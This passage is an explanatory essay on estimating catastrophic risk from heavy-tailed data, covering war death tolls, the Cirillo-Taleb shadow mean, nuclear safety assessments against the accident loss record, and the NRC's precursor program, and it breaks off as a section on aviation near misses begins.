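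Braumoeller's 2019 book *Only the Dead* separates how often conflicts start from how far they escalate. Braumoeller found that, outside the world wars, the typical rate of new conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half (Marginal Revolution, *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide*, 2019). He found no change in escalation. Assuming 50 wars a century, he estimated a 13 percent chance per century of a war whose battle deaths exceed 1 percent of humanity (Mershon Center, *What's preventing the next world war?*, 2019).

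In National Geographic's *Study Challenges Theory Modern Nations Are Less Warlike*, Pinker objected that counts of conflicts lump "trivial shots across the bow" together with real wars. Firing cruise missiles into Sudan in 1998 carried much less risk of escalation than invading Iraq in 2003. In a review of Braumoeller's book, Michael Spagat accepted that conflicts had not become steadily rarer but thought the case on escalation was weak. He argued that Braumoeller failed to reject the hypothesis that the tail index was the same before and after the Second World War, then treated the two distributions as identical, and also extended the curve to wars a hundred or even a thousand times deadlier than any in the data.

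In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to an earlier essay by Taleb, Pinker calls the long peace a fact about the past and denies that he ever ruled out a catastrophic war. He thinks the peace is more than luck, mainly because conquest of territory has almost vanished, conscription and military spending as a share of the economy have fallen, and developed countries no longer plan wars against each other. Unlike a count of wars, this kind of evidence can show a change long before the death tolls do. It is better evidence of how likely a war is than of how bad one would be, and Pinker grants that the chance of war may have fallen while the worst possible war became worse. He also warns that planning for every imaginable catastrophe does harm of its own, and gives the Iraq War as an example.

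### What a ceiling does to the mean

Clauset's fitted curve sets no upper limit on the size of a war. In Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he discusses its implication that the median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths is 1,339 years. He uses this figure to probe the model, not to make a forecast, and notes that human history is long enough to have contained such a war if the same rules had always applied. However, the world had fewer than a billion people until about 1800, so such a war was impossible for most of that history.

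Cirillo and Taleb build that limit into their calculation. Their tail index is about 0.63, which would make the mean infinite if the curve went on forever. They set a ceiling, H, at the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion and stretch the scale so that the ceiling moves out to infinity:

Z = L − H · ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)]

Here Y is a conflict's death toll, scaled to the 2015 population, and L is the threshold of 145,000. A toll of 10 million barely changes. A toll of 3.6 billion, half the world, becomes about 5 billion, and Z grows without limit as Y approaches H. Standard methods for unbounded tails then apply to Z. Converting the fitted curve back to real deaths gives a finite mean:

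E[Y] = L + (H − L) · e^(αk) · (αk)^α · Γ(1 − α, αk)

In this formula, k is the fitted curve's scale parameter divided by H, and Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function, which statistical software can evaluate. Cirillo and Taleb call the result the shadow mean because it is not directly visible in the record. The conflicts above the threshold killed 17.7 million people on average, in 2015 terms, and the published shadow mean is 36.9 million. The shadow mean is higher because the fitted curve allows for conflicts worse than the deadliest one on the list, which killed 19 percent of humanity. These worse conflicts are very unlikely but add a great deal to the mean.

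The exact ratio is uncertain. Putting the published parameters into the published formula gives a shadow mean of about 30 million, not 36.9 million. Changing only the shape parameter ξ by one standard error in either direction gives between 22 and 42 million, and changing it by two standard errors towards a lighter tail puts the shadow mean below the recorded average. Raising the ceiling to 9 billion people has less effect, increasing the published figure only to 40.4 million.

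Capping a war's deaths at the world's population also has little effect on the chance of most catastrophes. On the fitted curve, the cap lowers the chance that a conflict kills more than half of humanity by only about a fifth. If wars end long before that point, because armies collapse or governments surrender, the true chance could be much smaller.

### Famines, epidemics and wars together

Jacob Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* examined how often events of any kind kill a large share of humanity. He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and found 17 events that lasted less than a decade and killed at least 1 percent of the people then alive. Eight were famines, five were wars and four were epidemics. Eleven happened after 1500, a rate of about 0.02 events a year.

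Among catastrophes that killed more than 1 percent of humanity, the chance of one killing at least a share r was roughly proportional to 1/r, which is a power law with a tail index of 1. A catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent would then have a rate of 0.002 a year, or about a 5 percent chance in 25 years. If the index is estimated from 17 events, its standard error is about 0.24, and the 95 percent range for the rate of such a catastrophe runs from once in 170 years to once in 1,500. Steinhardt treats the 5 percent as a starting point and adds a personal estimate of another 10 percent for AI.

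The 1/r rule gives a rate of 1 in 5,000 a year for the death of everyone and an impossible 1 in 10,000 for the death of twice as many people as exist, so the curve has to bend down. If it bends only near the death of everyone, as in Cirillo and Taleb's method, the correction lowers the rate of events that kill at least 10 percent of humanity by about 5 percent, and the rate of those that kill at least 90 percent by about 60 percent. An earlier bend would lower both rates by more. Steinhardt's data also depart from the rule for smaller events. The rule predicts 0.2 events a year that kill at least 0.1 percent of humanity, but his lists contain 0.08 a year. He suggests that historians may have missed some of the smaller disasters, or that the true curve is a lognormal, in which case the rule's rate of 0.002 a year for events that kill at least 10 percent may be too high.

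## Nuclear accidents: engineering estimates against the loss record

People who study terrorism and war have little to go on besides past events. Nuclear engineers also know roughly how often pumps, valves and generators fail, and they can use those rates to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened, a method called probabilistic safety assessment. Nuclear power has also had enough accidents for researchers to compare these estimates with the record.

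### From component failures to core damage

An assessment starts with an initiating event that disturbs the plant, such as the loss of power from the grid. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette, 2022) gives the frequency of grid power loss in American data as about 0.031 per reactor-year, or once in 32 years for each reactor. The reactor shuts down, but its fuel keeps producing heat and the cooling pumps still need electricity. Suppose the plant has two diesel generators, either of which is enough to run the pumps, and each fails one time in 50.

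A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes. The failure here is "no emergency power", and the two generators sit under an AND gate because both have to fail. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1/50 × 1/50, or 1 in 2,500.

But one flood or one maintenance mistake can disable both generators, so the tree needs an OR gate with a second route to the same failure. If 10 percent of generator failures have a shared cause, the chance of losing both that way is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. The chance of two separate failures is 0.018², or about 0.0003. The total is about 0.0023, nearly six times the first answer.

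An event tree starts with the initiating event and branches wherever a safety function can succeed or fail. Suppose operators without emergency power fail to restore electricity in time on one occasion in ten.

| Emergency power | Electricity restored in time | Result | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Core stays cool | Once in 32 reactor-years |
| Fails | Yes | Core stays cool | Once in 15,000 reactor-years |
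| Fails | No | Core damage | Once in 140,000 reactor-years |

The last frequency is 0.031 × 0.0023 × 0.1. The plant's core-damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all branches that end in core damage, across all initiating events. Real assessments are very large. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) reports that the one for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has 309 event trees, 4,260 fault trees and more than 10,000 pages of documentation. Further stages estimate how often radiation escapes and how it affects the public. A common rule of thumb is that large releases are a tenth as frequent as core damage.

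The estimates are tiny because they multiply the probabilities of separate failures, so they depend heavily on how independent those failures are. Ayoub and colleagues let the share of failures with a common cause range from 2 to 20 percent. Across that range, the estimated frequency in the example rises from once in 410,000 reactor-years to once in 76,000. The total also omits any accident sequence that nobody thought of. Of the significant near-accidents at American plants between 2000 and 2010, 30 percent were missing from the regulator's models.

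### Three accidents where one was expected

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) compares predicted nuclear accidents with those that had occurred. Typical assessments estimated the frequency of core damage at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 reactor-years. At the higher rate, about one such accident would be expected in the 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years the world had accumulated by then. There had been three, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, or five if each of the three damaged Fukushima reactors is counted separately. The predicted number of large radiation releases was about 0.1, but two to four had occurred.

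Three accidents where one was expected could be bad luck, since the chance of three or more at the predicted frequency was between 8 and 19 percent. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for the large releases, because the chance of two or more was at most about 1 percent. However, the predictions were for light-water reactors, the most common type, and Chernobyl was a Soviet graphite-moderated design with weaknesses that light-water reactors lack. If Chernobyl is excluded, Fukushima is the only site with a large release, and the chance of at least one was 10 to 14 percent. Sornette and colleagues consider these counts too small for broad conclusions.

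To get more data, they turned to smaller accidents. The energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool had compiled 99 events at nuclear facilities that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. Above about $30 million, the losses followed a power law with a tail index of about 0.7, which implies an infinite mean. They compared these losses with a curve from a 1975 American safety study, which falls quickly beyond $1 billion. Losses above $1 billion were about a hundred times more frequent in the record than on the curve.

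### How a cascade makes a power law

Sornette and colleagues suggest that the safety studies underestimated cascades, in which one failure sets off the next. In their model, an accident continues to another stage with probability β (beta), and each stage does Λ (lambda) times as much damage as the stage before.

The chance of getting through at least n stages is βⁿ, and when Λ is above 1 the damage by then is roughly proportional to Λⁿ. Reaching x times the initial damage therefore takes about ln(x)/ln(Λ) stages, and the chance of that is

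P(damage > x) ≈ β^(ln x / ln Λ) = x^(−α), where α = ln(1/β) / ln(Λ)

With β = 0.5 and Λ = 2.7, α is 0.693/0.993, or 0.70. About one accident in a thousand gets through ten stages, and the tenth does about 20,000 times as much damage as the initial event. Each stage is half as likely as the one before but 2.7 times as harmful, so it adds more to the expected loss, which makes the mean infinite. The mean is finite only if β × Λ is below 1.

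The values that Sornette and colleagues actually fitted are much closer to 1. They got β = 0.9 and Λ = 1.05 for the old safety study, and β = 0.95 and Λ = 1.10 for the record. The product is 0.945 in one case and 1.045 in the other. Engineers who were about 5 percent too optimistic about each number would thus have predicted a tail index of about 2.2 when the true one was about 0.5. (The fitted ranges for β and Λ are wide enough to include the direct estimate of 0.7.)

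Very different pairs of β and Λ give the same tail index, so these values should not be read as measurements of real safety barriers, and the loss record cannot show which barrier is weak. The model explains how an ordinary process, with no special mechanism for disasters, can produce a very heavy tail.

In this model, if Λ is below 1, each stage does less damage than the last, and the total has a ceiling. With Λ = 0.5, for example, the later stages add a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, which together never exceed the initial damage. At exactly 1, the tail is exponential. Stopping more accidents at each stage (a lower β) makes disasters rarer, but the power law remains as long as Λ is above 1. Measures that limit how much worse each stage can be, such as strong containment or distance from cities, could remove the power law by bringing Λ down to 1 or below.

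### Fewer accidents, with a heavier tail

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, expanded the list to 174 events from 1946 to 2014. They measured severity in 2013 dollars, counting each death as $6 million, and analysed losses of at least $20 million. The frequency of such events had fallen since the 1970s, with a marked drop after Chernobyl, and had settled at 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor-year, or about one a year worldwide.

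Severity had changed too. The median loss was $283 million before 1980 and $77 million afterwards, which the paper describes as a fall by a factor of about 3.5 following Three Mile Island. But the tail had become much heavier. Losses before 1980 had an exponential tail, while later ones followed a power law with a tail index of about 0.55. Fukushima alone, at $166 billion, made up about 60 percent of all the damage on the list.

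One reading is that the reforms after Three Mile Island prevented many moderate accidents without preventing the worst ones. The 2012 paper, however, had split its events at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and found that the frequency changed a great deal between periods but the severity distribution did not change significantly.

The evidence for a heavier tail is weaker than the evidence for a lower median. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which separated the two periods (p = 0.015), has little power to detect differences in the far tail. Wheatley and colleagues also chose 1980 as the dividing year partly because the plotted losses seemed to change there, and choosing a break after seeing the data was also a problem in the dispute over wars. The lower median doesn't necessarily mean that plants became safer, because better reporting of small accidents would also lower it.

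The costs are also uncertain. The 2015 list puts Three Mile Island at $2.8 billion, and a revised list, reproduced in Beyond Nuclear's *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible*, puts it at $11 billion. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues' *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (2018) gives $110 billion to $225 billion, nearly all for safety changes at other plants around the world. One can reasonably leave those changes out because they had benefits. If they are counted, one of the three costliest nuclear accidents in history happened in March 1979, during the period that supposedly had a thin tail.

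### Checking the forecast

In April 2015, Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of a loss at least as large as Three Mile Island's (using the $2.8 billion figure) within ten years. They estimated the same chance of a loss at least as large as Chernobyl's within 27 years, and one at least as large as Fukushima's within 50, but warned of "tremendous estimation uncertainty".

No nuclear accident since then has damaged a power reactor as badly as Three Mile Island. For the most recent year, the International Atomic Energy Agency's public list, *Events*, includes no event at a power reactor above level 2 on the seven-level international scale. Projectiles struck at or near Iran's Bushehr plant several times in the spring of 2026, but the 2015 study covers only unintentional events.

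A purely financial loss is harder to rule out. From late 2021, the French utility EDF shut down a number of reactors because of cracks in their pipes and lost output worth billions of euros. Whether this was an accident is debatable. The 2018 database leaves out some costs of defects shared by many plants, because those costs often can't be tied to a single event.

If the French losses don't count, the record is evidence against the forecast, but only weak evidence. An even chance of such a loss in ten years implies a 45 percent chance of none by November 2026. The absence of a loss should therefore only about halve the odds on this forecast against the view that such a loss was impossible. The same researchers had already lengthened their estimates. A University of Sussex announcement gave 10 to 20 years for an accident like Three Mile Island, and *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*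 (2016) gave 60 to 150 years for one at least as costly as Fukushima.

The mean yearly loss is even harder to estimate because, with a tail index of 0.55, it depends on the assumed maximum loss. Wheatley and colleagues calculated the mean loss per event under three assumed maximums. Since there is about one event a year, the mean loss per event is roughly the mean yearly loss.

| Largest possible loss | Mean yearly loss | Per reactor |
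|---|---|---|
| Same as Fukushima | $1.5 billion | $4 million |
| 10 times Fukushima | $5.4 billion | $14 million |
| 100 times Fukushima | $20 billion | $53 million |

An engineering calculation gives a similar answer. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues multiplied a core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 by an average cost of $100 billion, which comes to $10 million per reactor-year. That is about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times lower than the comparable cost for fossil fuels. A very heavy tail doesn't by itself make an activity more harmful than the alternatives, and the 2015 study makes a similar point about deaths from coal smoke.

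### Was Fukushima a dragon king?

*Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (Wheatley and Sornette, 2015) compares several tests for disasters that are too large for the curve that fits the rest, including one based on gaps between events. The title refers to Sornette's idea that such disasters exist.

If losses follow a power law, their logarithms follow an exponential distribution. The test ranks the logarithms from largest to smallest and multiplies the gap between each value and the next one down by the value's rank. In an exponential sample, these weighted gaps all have the same expected size, 1/α. The test then divides the average weighted gap for the suspected dragon kings, here the three costliest accidents after 1980, by the average for everything else. The F distribution gives the chance of a ratio at least that large under the power law.

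| Accident | Loss | Gap to next loss (natural log) | Rank × gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima, 2011 | $166 billion | 1.64 | 1.6 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | $32 billion | 0.73 | 1.5 |
| Tsuruga, 1995 | $15.5 billion | 1.99 | 6.0 |

The last column averages 3.0, compared with 1.6 for the smaller accidents. Chance alone would produce a ratio that large, about 1.85, roughly 10 percent of the time. Wheatley and colleagues report p-values from 0.086 to 0.11, depending on the threshold.

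This is suggestive at best. Nearly all the effect comes from the gap between Tsuruga and the next most expensive accident, at $2.1 billion, while Fukushima's lead over Chernobyl is unremarkable. The 2018 cost estimates put two events from after 1980 between $8.8 billion and $16.1 billion and raise Chernobyl to at least $213 billion, so the largest gap is no longer the one below Tsuruga.

The case looks stronger when severity is measured by the amount of radiation released. On a scale where each unit means ten times as much radiation, Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the 1957 explosion at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union score between 7.3 and 8.0. The next highest score is 5.2. Tests based on gaps are poor at detecting a tight cluster, so Wheatley and colleagues compared an exponential curve alone with a mixture of an exponential and a small bell curve at the top. The mixture fitted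 better (p = 0.04) and gave each of the four accidents at least a 94 percent chance of belonging to the upper group.

A separate group makes physical sense if accidents become uncontrollable past a certain point. But there are only 15 data points, and the p-value rises to 0.06 when Wheatley and Sornette include the top 20. Three Mile Island's second place is also odd, since Sornette and colleagues had excluded it from their large releases because so little radioactive material escaped.

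Wheatley and Sornette show that such tests easily go wrong. They drew simulated samples of 30 values, with no outliers, from a distribution with a somewhat heavier tail than the tests assume. In about half of the samples an analyst would not have noticed the wrong assumption, and the tests then found false outliers 30 to 50 percent of the time instead of the intended 10 percent.

### A design height from the tide record

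Fukushima also shows the risk of taking the worst case directly from the historical record. When the utility TEPCO planned the plant in the 1960s, it set the design height for tsunamis at 3.1 metres, the height that the wave from the 1960 Chilean earthquake had reached at a nearby port. TEPCO later raised the figure to 5.7 metres. The tsunami of March 2011 reached about 14 metres at the site, far above its sea defences. It flooded emergency generators and electrical equipment at several reactors, making it what fault-tree analysts call a common cause of failure.

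The rule has the same flaw as building levees to the height of the worst past flood. Suppose a plant will run for 40 years and its designers have 40 years of tide records. If the danger is constant, the highest wave of those 80 years is as likely to come after the plant opens as before. A wall built to the old maximum has an even chance of being too low, and the designers cannot tell from the record by how much.

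Other evidence gave a better answer. Geologists had found sand that a great tsunami left far inland in 869, and in 2008 TEPCO's own engineers calculated that an offshore earthquake could send a wave of more than 15 metres to the site. Another warning came in 1999, when a high tide and strong winds partly flooded the Blayais plant in France, cutting some of its power supplies and damaging safety equipment. The 2018 database lists this flood as a forerunner of Fukushima, but it did not harm the reactors, so it would add almost nothing to a record of losses.

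### How far to trust the comparison

Specialists in safety assessment object that critics compare estimates with a loss record that covers different risks. Many assessments cover only normal operation, or only failures that start inside the plant. They usually consider one reactor at a time and assume a good safety culture. A figure with that scope was never meant to include a tsunami that disables three reactors, and engineers mostly use it to compare designs or find weak points. This is a fair defence of the method, but a weaker one when governments and insurers treat the figure as the total risk, which they sometimes do because they have nothing better.

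Sovacool and his colleagues built the loss record largely from English-language press reports, company filings and similar documents, and Sornette and colleagues say it isn't reliable enough to support policy recommendations. It also mixes very different facilities. Seven of the fifteen costliest events on the 2015 list happened at Rocky Flats, Kyshtym or Sellafield, which all have military origins. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues later called it "improper and misleading" to include weapons and experimental facilities. All seven events happened before 1980, though, so they affect the comparison between periods more than the heavy tail after that year.

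Researchers at ETH Zurich, where Sornette and Kröger worked, built a new database to address some of these problems. It relies mainly on official sources, and an expert in nuclear technology reviewed the entries. The 2018 version had 870 events at civilian facilities. Three of them, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, still accounted for nearly 80 percent of the total cost.

The database has since grown to 1,250 events. *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database* reports that 52 percent of them began outside the "nuclear island", the part of the plant that contains the reactor, and that human and organisational factors contributed about as much as technical ones. The events most often affected emergency power and emergency cooling. In *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power risks*, Ayoub and Sornette (2022) attribute 95 percent of the risk to external factors and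 calculate that new designs focused on those factors could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one every 300 years worldwide.

Another objection is that the industry learns, so old accidents are weak evidence about current plants. After Three Mile Island, for instance, operators got full-scale control-room simulators and new emergency procedures. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers face the same problem with every client and still find stable patterns. Rose and Sweeting estimated one core-melt accident per 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no improvement over time, but with so few accidents even a large improvement would be hard to detect.

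Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues used a larger sample, scoring American near-accidents by how close each came to core damage. By this measure, the frequency of core damage fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island and is now below 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, in line with current safety assessments. This is good evidence that American plants became safer. However, the scores come partly from the same kind of model they are supposed to check, and the scores may miss rare events beyond what a plant was designed to withstand.

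## Nuclear precursors: scoring the accidents that did not happen

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has studied near-accidents systematically since 1979. Its Accident Sequence Precursor program searches plant operators' reports for precursors, which are events that did little or no harm but completed part of a path to a catastrophe. It then estimates how likely each one was to end in core damage. Since 1969, when the program's records start, American power reactors have had one core-damage accident, at Three Mile Island, and hundreds of precursors. If these estimates are sound, they contain far more information about the worst accidents than a list of losses does.

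The idea came from the Lewis Committee, which reviewed the 1975 American safety study whose damage curve later turned out to be far below the loss record. In 1978 the committee asked the NRC to apply the study's methods to real events as they occurred. Work began in June 1979, less than three months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, calls the timing unfortunate. People wanted to know how close other plants had come to the same accident, so the program concentrated on scoring single events and paid less attention to which kinds of precursor were most common.

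### One event, step by step

On July 24, 2024, unit 1 of the South Texas nuclear plant lost its outside power. The reactor shut down automatically, and the emergency diesel generators and backup water pumps started.

Federal law requires operators to report such events. Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute", because NRC inspectors work at every plant and the penalties are severe. Reviewers at Idaho National Laboratory check each report against a list of warning signs, such as a loss of outside power or a failed safety system, and discard about 85 percent.

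For the remaining events, an NRC analyst adjusts a computer model of that plant, made of event trees and fault trees, to match what happened. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the process. The analyst assigns a probability of 1 to the event that started the trouble and to the failure of any equipment that broke or was out of service. Equipment that worked keeps its usual probability of failure, because it could have failed that day. The model then gives the conditional core-damage probability, the chance of core damage given what had already gone wrong.

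The two-generator plant from the section on nuclear accidents, with the same invented branch probabilities, illustrates the calculation. The grid has already failed, so the calculation leaves out the frequency of grid failures. The score is the chance that the plant has no emergency power multiplied by the one-in-ten chance that operators fail to restore outside power in time.

| State of the generators when the grid fails | Chance of no emergency power | Conditional core-damage probability |
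|---|---|---|
| Both in service | 0.0023 | 1 in 4,300 |
| One out for planned maintenance | 0.02 | 1 in 500 |
| One fails to start | 0.12 | 1 in 86 |

In the last row, the second generator's chance of failure rises from 2 percent to nearly 12 percent, because whatever stopped the first may also stop the second. Shutting down the first for planned maintenance would not be evidence that the second might fail. The score therefore depends heavily on whether the analyst thinks both machines could have the same fault.

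NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives South Texas a much lower score, 4 in a million. Real plants have protection that the example leaves out, such as pumps that run on the reactor's own steam and don't need the generators.

Many precursors involve no emergency. Suppose a test reveals that one generator has been broken for 90 days, for a reason that doesn't affect the other. The chance of a grid failure in that time is about 0.0076. The broken generator raises the chance of core damage after a grid failure from 0.00023 to 0.002. Multiplying 0.0076 by the difference gives an added risk of core damage of about 1 in 74,000.

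An event generally counts as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million. The NRC calls it "important" at 1 in 10,000 and "significant" at 1 in 1,000.

### The first estimates, and the accident inside them

In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) screened about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, reviewed 529 in detail and identified 169 precursors. From the scores, they estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. In a sequel with the same title, Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues (1984) revised the estimate for those years to 2.3 per 1,000. For 1980 and 1981, they reported 58 precursors and a rate of 0.16 per 1,000, about fourteen times lower.

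American reactors ran for a little over 400 reactor-years between 1969 and 1979. A rate of 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years implies about one accident in that time, and there was one, at Three Mile Island. The agreement is partly circular, because Three Mile Island was one of the 169 precursors and supplied about half of the original estimate. According to the preface to the 1982 study, the estimate could be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high.

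Two other events supplied most of the rest. At Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, an engineer checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that disabled all of unit 1's emergency core cooling. At Rancho Seco in California in 1978, an electrical fault cut off the main water supply to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Faulty instruments led operators to think the generators still had enough water. The NRC now scores these events at 0.4 and 0.3, and the next highest score on its list is 0.03.

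The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the nuclear industry's own safety body, said the 1982 estimate was 30 times too high. It argued that the study's standard event trees ignored real equipment and gave operators too little credit for improvising. That was a reasonable complaint, because the trees were meant to represent dozens of different plants. But Minogue (1983), in *Interim Research Information Letter 136 for the Accident Sequence Precursor Program*, points out that the institute also counted reactor-years into 1982 without adding the precursors from the extra years, and assumed that repairs made after the accidents would work. Repairs are relevant to a forecast, but they don't change how much risk there was in the 1970s. An NRC memo to licensing boards, Purple (1982), in *Board Notification*, described the study as a contractor's assessment of past risk, and separately estimated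 that changes the NRC had already required should deal with about 85 percent of that risk.

Minogue, who ran the NRC's research office, thought the frequency of core damage was the least reliable number the program produced. People have observed the start of an accident path many times, but each later step depends more on calculation. The first study's failure rate for backup water pumps, for example, came from just eight events.

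The later record fits the lower estimate better. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1979 without another core-damage accident. At 2.3 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, we would expect about nine. At 1.6 per 10,000, we would expect about 0.6, so having none is unremarkable. The reforms after Three Mile Island may have worked, or the first estimate may have been too high all along, and we can't tell which from the absence of accidents.

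### Two events out of 74

The NRC still publishes the results every year, most recently in its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026). For 2024, the NRC reviewed 165 event reports and analysed 24 of them more closely. It identified ten precursors, including one from an inspection. Six involved diesel generators or their ventilation. One faulty generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania counted as two precursors because it affected both reactors.

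From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period since the program began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65 percent of the total risk from all 74. On average, each of these two carried about 67 times the risk of each of the others.

So the precursor record is concentrated too, and a short stretch of it can mislead. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) lists seven important precursors between 2010 and 2012 and none in the next six years. A risk assessment based only on those six years would have included plenty of precursors, but none of the kind that contributes most to risk.

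The problem is milder than with deaths or dollars, though. A probability can't exceed 1, so the average score is always finite and nobody has to guess an upper limit. But the score measures only the chance of core damage. It doesn't distinguish an accident that stays inside the containment building from one that forces a city to evacuate, so estimating the severity of the worst accidents still requires the loss record and separate models.

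### Davis-Besse

In early 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that boric acid from the reactor's coolant had leaked through cracked nozzles and eaten a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining held in the pressure at that spot. The NRC's analysis also included two problems with equipment the plant would have needed if the lid had burst. Debris might have blocked the sump that collects spilled coolant, and the pumps that recirculate it might have failed.

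The combined score was 6 in 1,000, or about 1 in 170. No American event since then has reached 1 in 1,000. A list of deaths or radiation releases would not include Davis-Besse, because the lid held.

The score is less reliable than one for a broken generator. Engineers have tested diesel generators thousands of times, but they had no comparable experience with corroded vessel lids, so any estimate of how likely the lining was to burst had to rely on calculations and judgment.

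The corrosion had also been developing for years before anyone found it. Long delays are common. Between 2009 and 2018, the NRC counted 90 precursors that involved faulty or unavailable equipment without an emergency. In 23 of them the fault had existed for at least a decade, and nine of those faults dated from the plant's construction. A low count in a given year may therefore mean that people found few of the existing faults.

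Davis-Besse appears seven times on the NRC's list of significant precursors. In September 1977, a relief valve there stuck open. Eighteen months later, a stuck-open relief valve and a loss of feedwater led to the accident at Three Mile Island. In 1985, Davis-Besse lost feedwater and its relief valve again failed to close properly, an event the NRC scored at 1 in 100. The operators closed a backup valve and restored the water supply.

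This is probably the best case for studying precursors, since the 1977 event revealed part of the sequence that a real accident soon followed. But the warning was harder to recognize at the time than it looks in hindsight. The list has dozens of other significant precursors, most of which were not followed by an accident, and no program existed in 1977 to score any of them.

### Why the scores don't simply add up

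The obvious way to turn scores into an accident rate is to add them up and divide by exposure:

estimated rate = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / T

Each p is the conditional core-damage probability of one precursor, or the added probability from a fault, and T is the number of reactor-years. This calculation can count the same danger twice.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each plant has only one generator, and that the core is damaged whenever the grid fails while the generator is broken. The grid fails 0.03 times per reactor-year, and the generator is broken 2 percent of the time. In 10,000 reactor-years, the expected number of accidents is 10,000 × 0.03 × 0.02, or 6.

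If an analyst finds about 300 grid failures in the reports and scores each at 0.02, the scores total 6. The reports also show generators broken for a total of 200 reactor-years, and at 0.03 grid failures a year, those periods total 6 as well. Either total is right on its own, but adding them gives 12 because it counts the same path twice. A path that requires three separate failures could be counted three times.

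The NRC has rules against some kinds of double counting. If an emergency happens while equipment is already faulty, analysts score the event once as an emergency and once as an equipment fault, then keep the higher score. They also check whether a plant's model already allows for equipment being out for maintenance. These rules help within a single event, but the double counting in the example comes from adding the scores of separate events.

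Errors in the scores can also be linked. The first study estimated the failure rate for backup water pumps from only eight events, so chance alone gives the rate a standard error of about 35 percent. If the rate is too high, every score that uses it is too high, and averaging over more precursors of the same type won't remove the error.

Statisticians including Vicki Bier, Roger Cooke, Louis Goossens and Lee Abramson developed other ways to combine precursors. Bier and Yi (1995), in *A Bayesian method for analyzing dependencies in precursor data*, used Bayesian statistics, in which analysts start with a range of plausible values and revise it as events occur. Considering the steps of a path together is useful because a precursor usually includes successes as well as failures. If the grid fails and both generators start, we should raise our estimate of how often the grid fails and slightly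 lower our estimate for the generators. Adding up scores with fixed failure rates captures only the first change.

Comparing totals from different years can also mislead. Sattison advises against inferring overall risk trends from the program's reports, because the NRC repeatedly changed its selection criteria and improved its models. Cottrell and colleagues avoid part of this problem by calculating the figures for the 1970s and 1980–81 on the same basis, but they say only that the fall between them indicates a downward trend.

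### What the method needs, and what it misses

Scoring a precursor requires a model of the path to disaster, a known set of safety barriers along it, and a failure rate for each barrier. It also requires operators to report events that hurt nobody. Few industries have all of these, and nuclear power has them only in part. Plants typically don't have to report the failure of one pump or generator when others in the system do the same job, although two such failures at once could matter a great deal.

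The plant models also have gaps. According to the NRC, some of them omitted earthquakes until December 2017 and high winds until 2020. In 2024 most models still did not cover fires or floods inside the plant, so analysts had to assess these separately, often without exact numbers. These gaps matter because Browns Ferry was a fire, and Fukushima began with an earthquake and a flood. Of the 90 faulty-equipment precursors from 2009 to 2018, 19 involved flood protection.

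A precursor can sometimes reveal an accident path that risk models omit. Minogue lists finding such paths as one of the program's three aims and gives Rancho Seco as an example. When water reached the dry steam generators there, it cooled the reactor so abruptly that engineers began to study whether such a shock could crack the vessel, which was arguably a new class of accident for risk models. In the 1980–81 study, about 47 percent of the estimated risk for pressurised-water reactors, the more common American type, came from events that did not fit the standard event trees easily. This is a worrying share for anyone relying on those trees, though the analysts were able to find the paths without another accident like Three Mile Island.

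They could do so only because something had visibly gone wrong and someone recognised where it might lead. If a path to an accident has never begun, there is no event to report. If it begins with an event that nobody recognises as dangerous, the reviewers will discard the report along with the harmless 85 percent.

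## Aviation near misses: the warnings before the 2025 Washington collision

Airlines make so many flights that even rare problems leave a long record. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics in the United States have been able to send confidential reports to NASA. NASA removes the names, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and runs air traffic control, cannot use the reports to punish anyone. Airlines and the FAA have similar voluntary programs. Controllers must also report certain events, such as a loss of separation, when two aircraft come closer than the rules allow.

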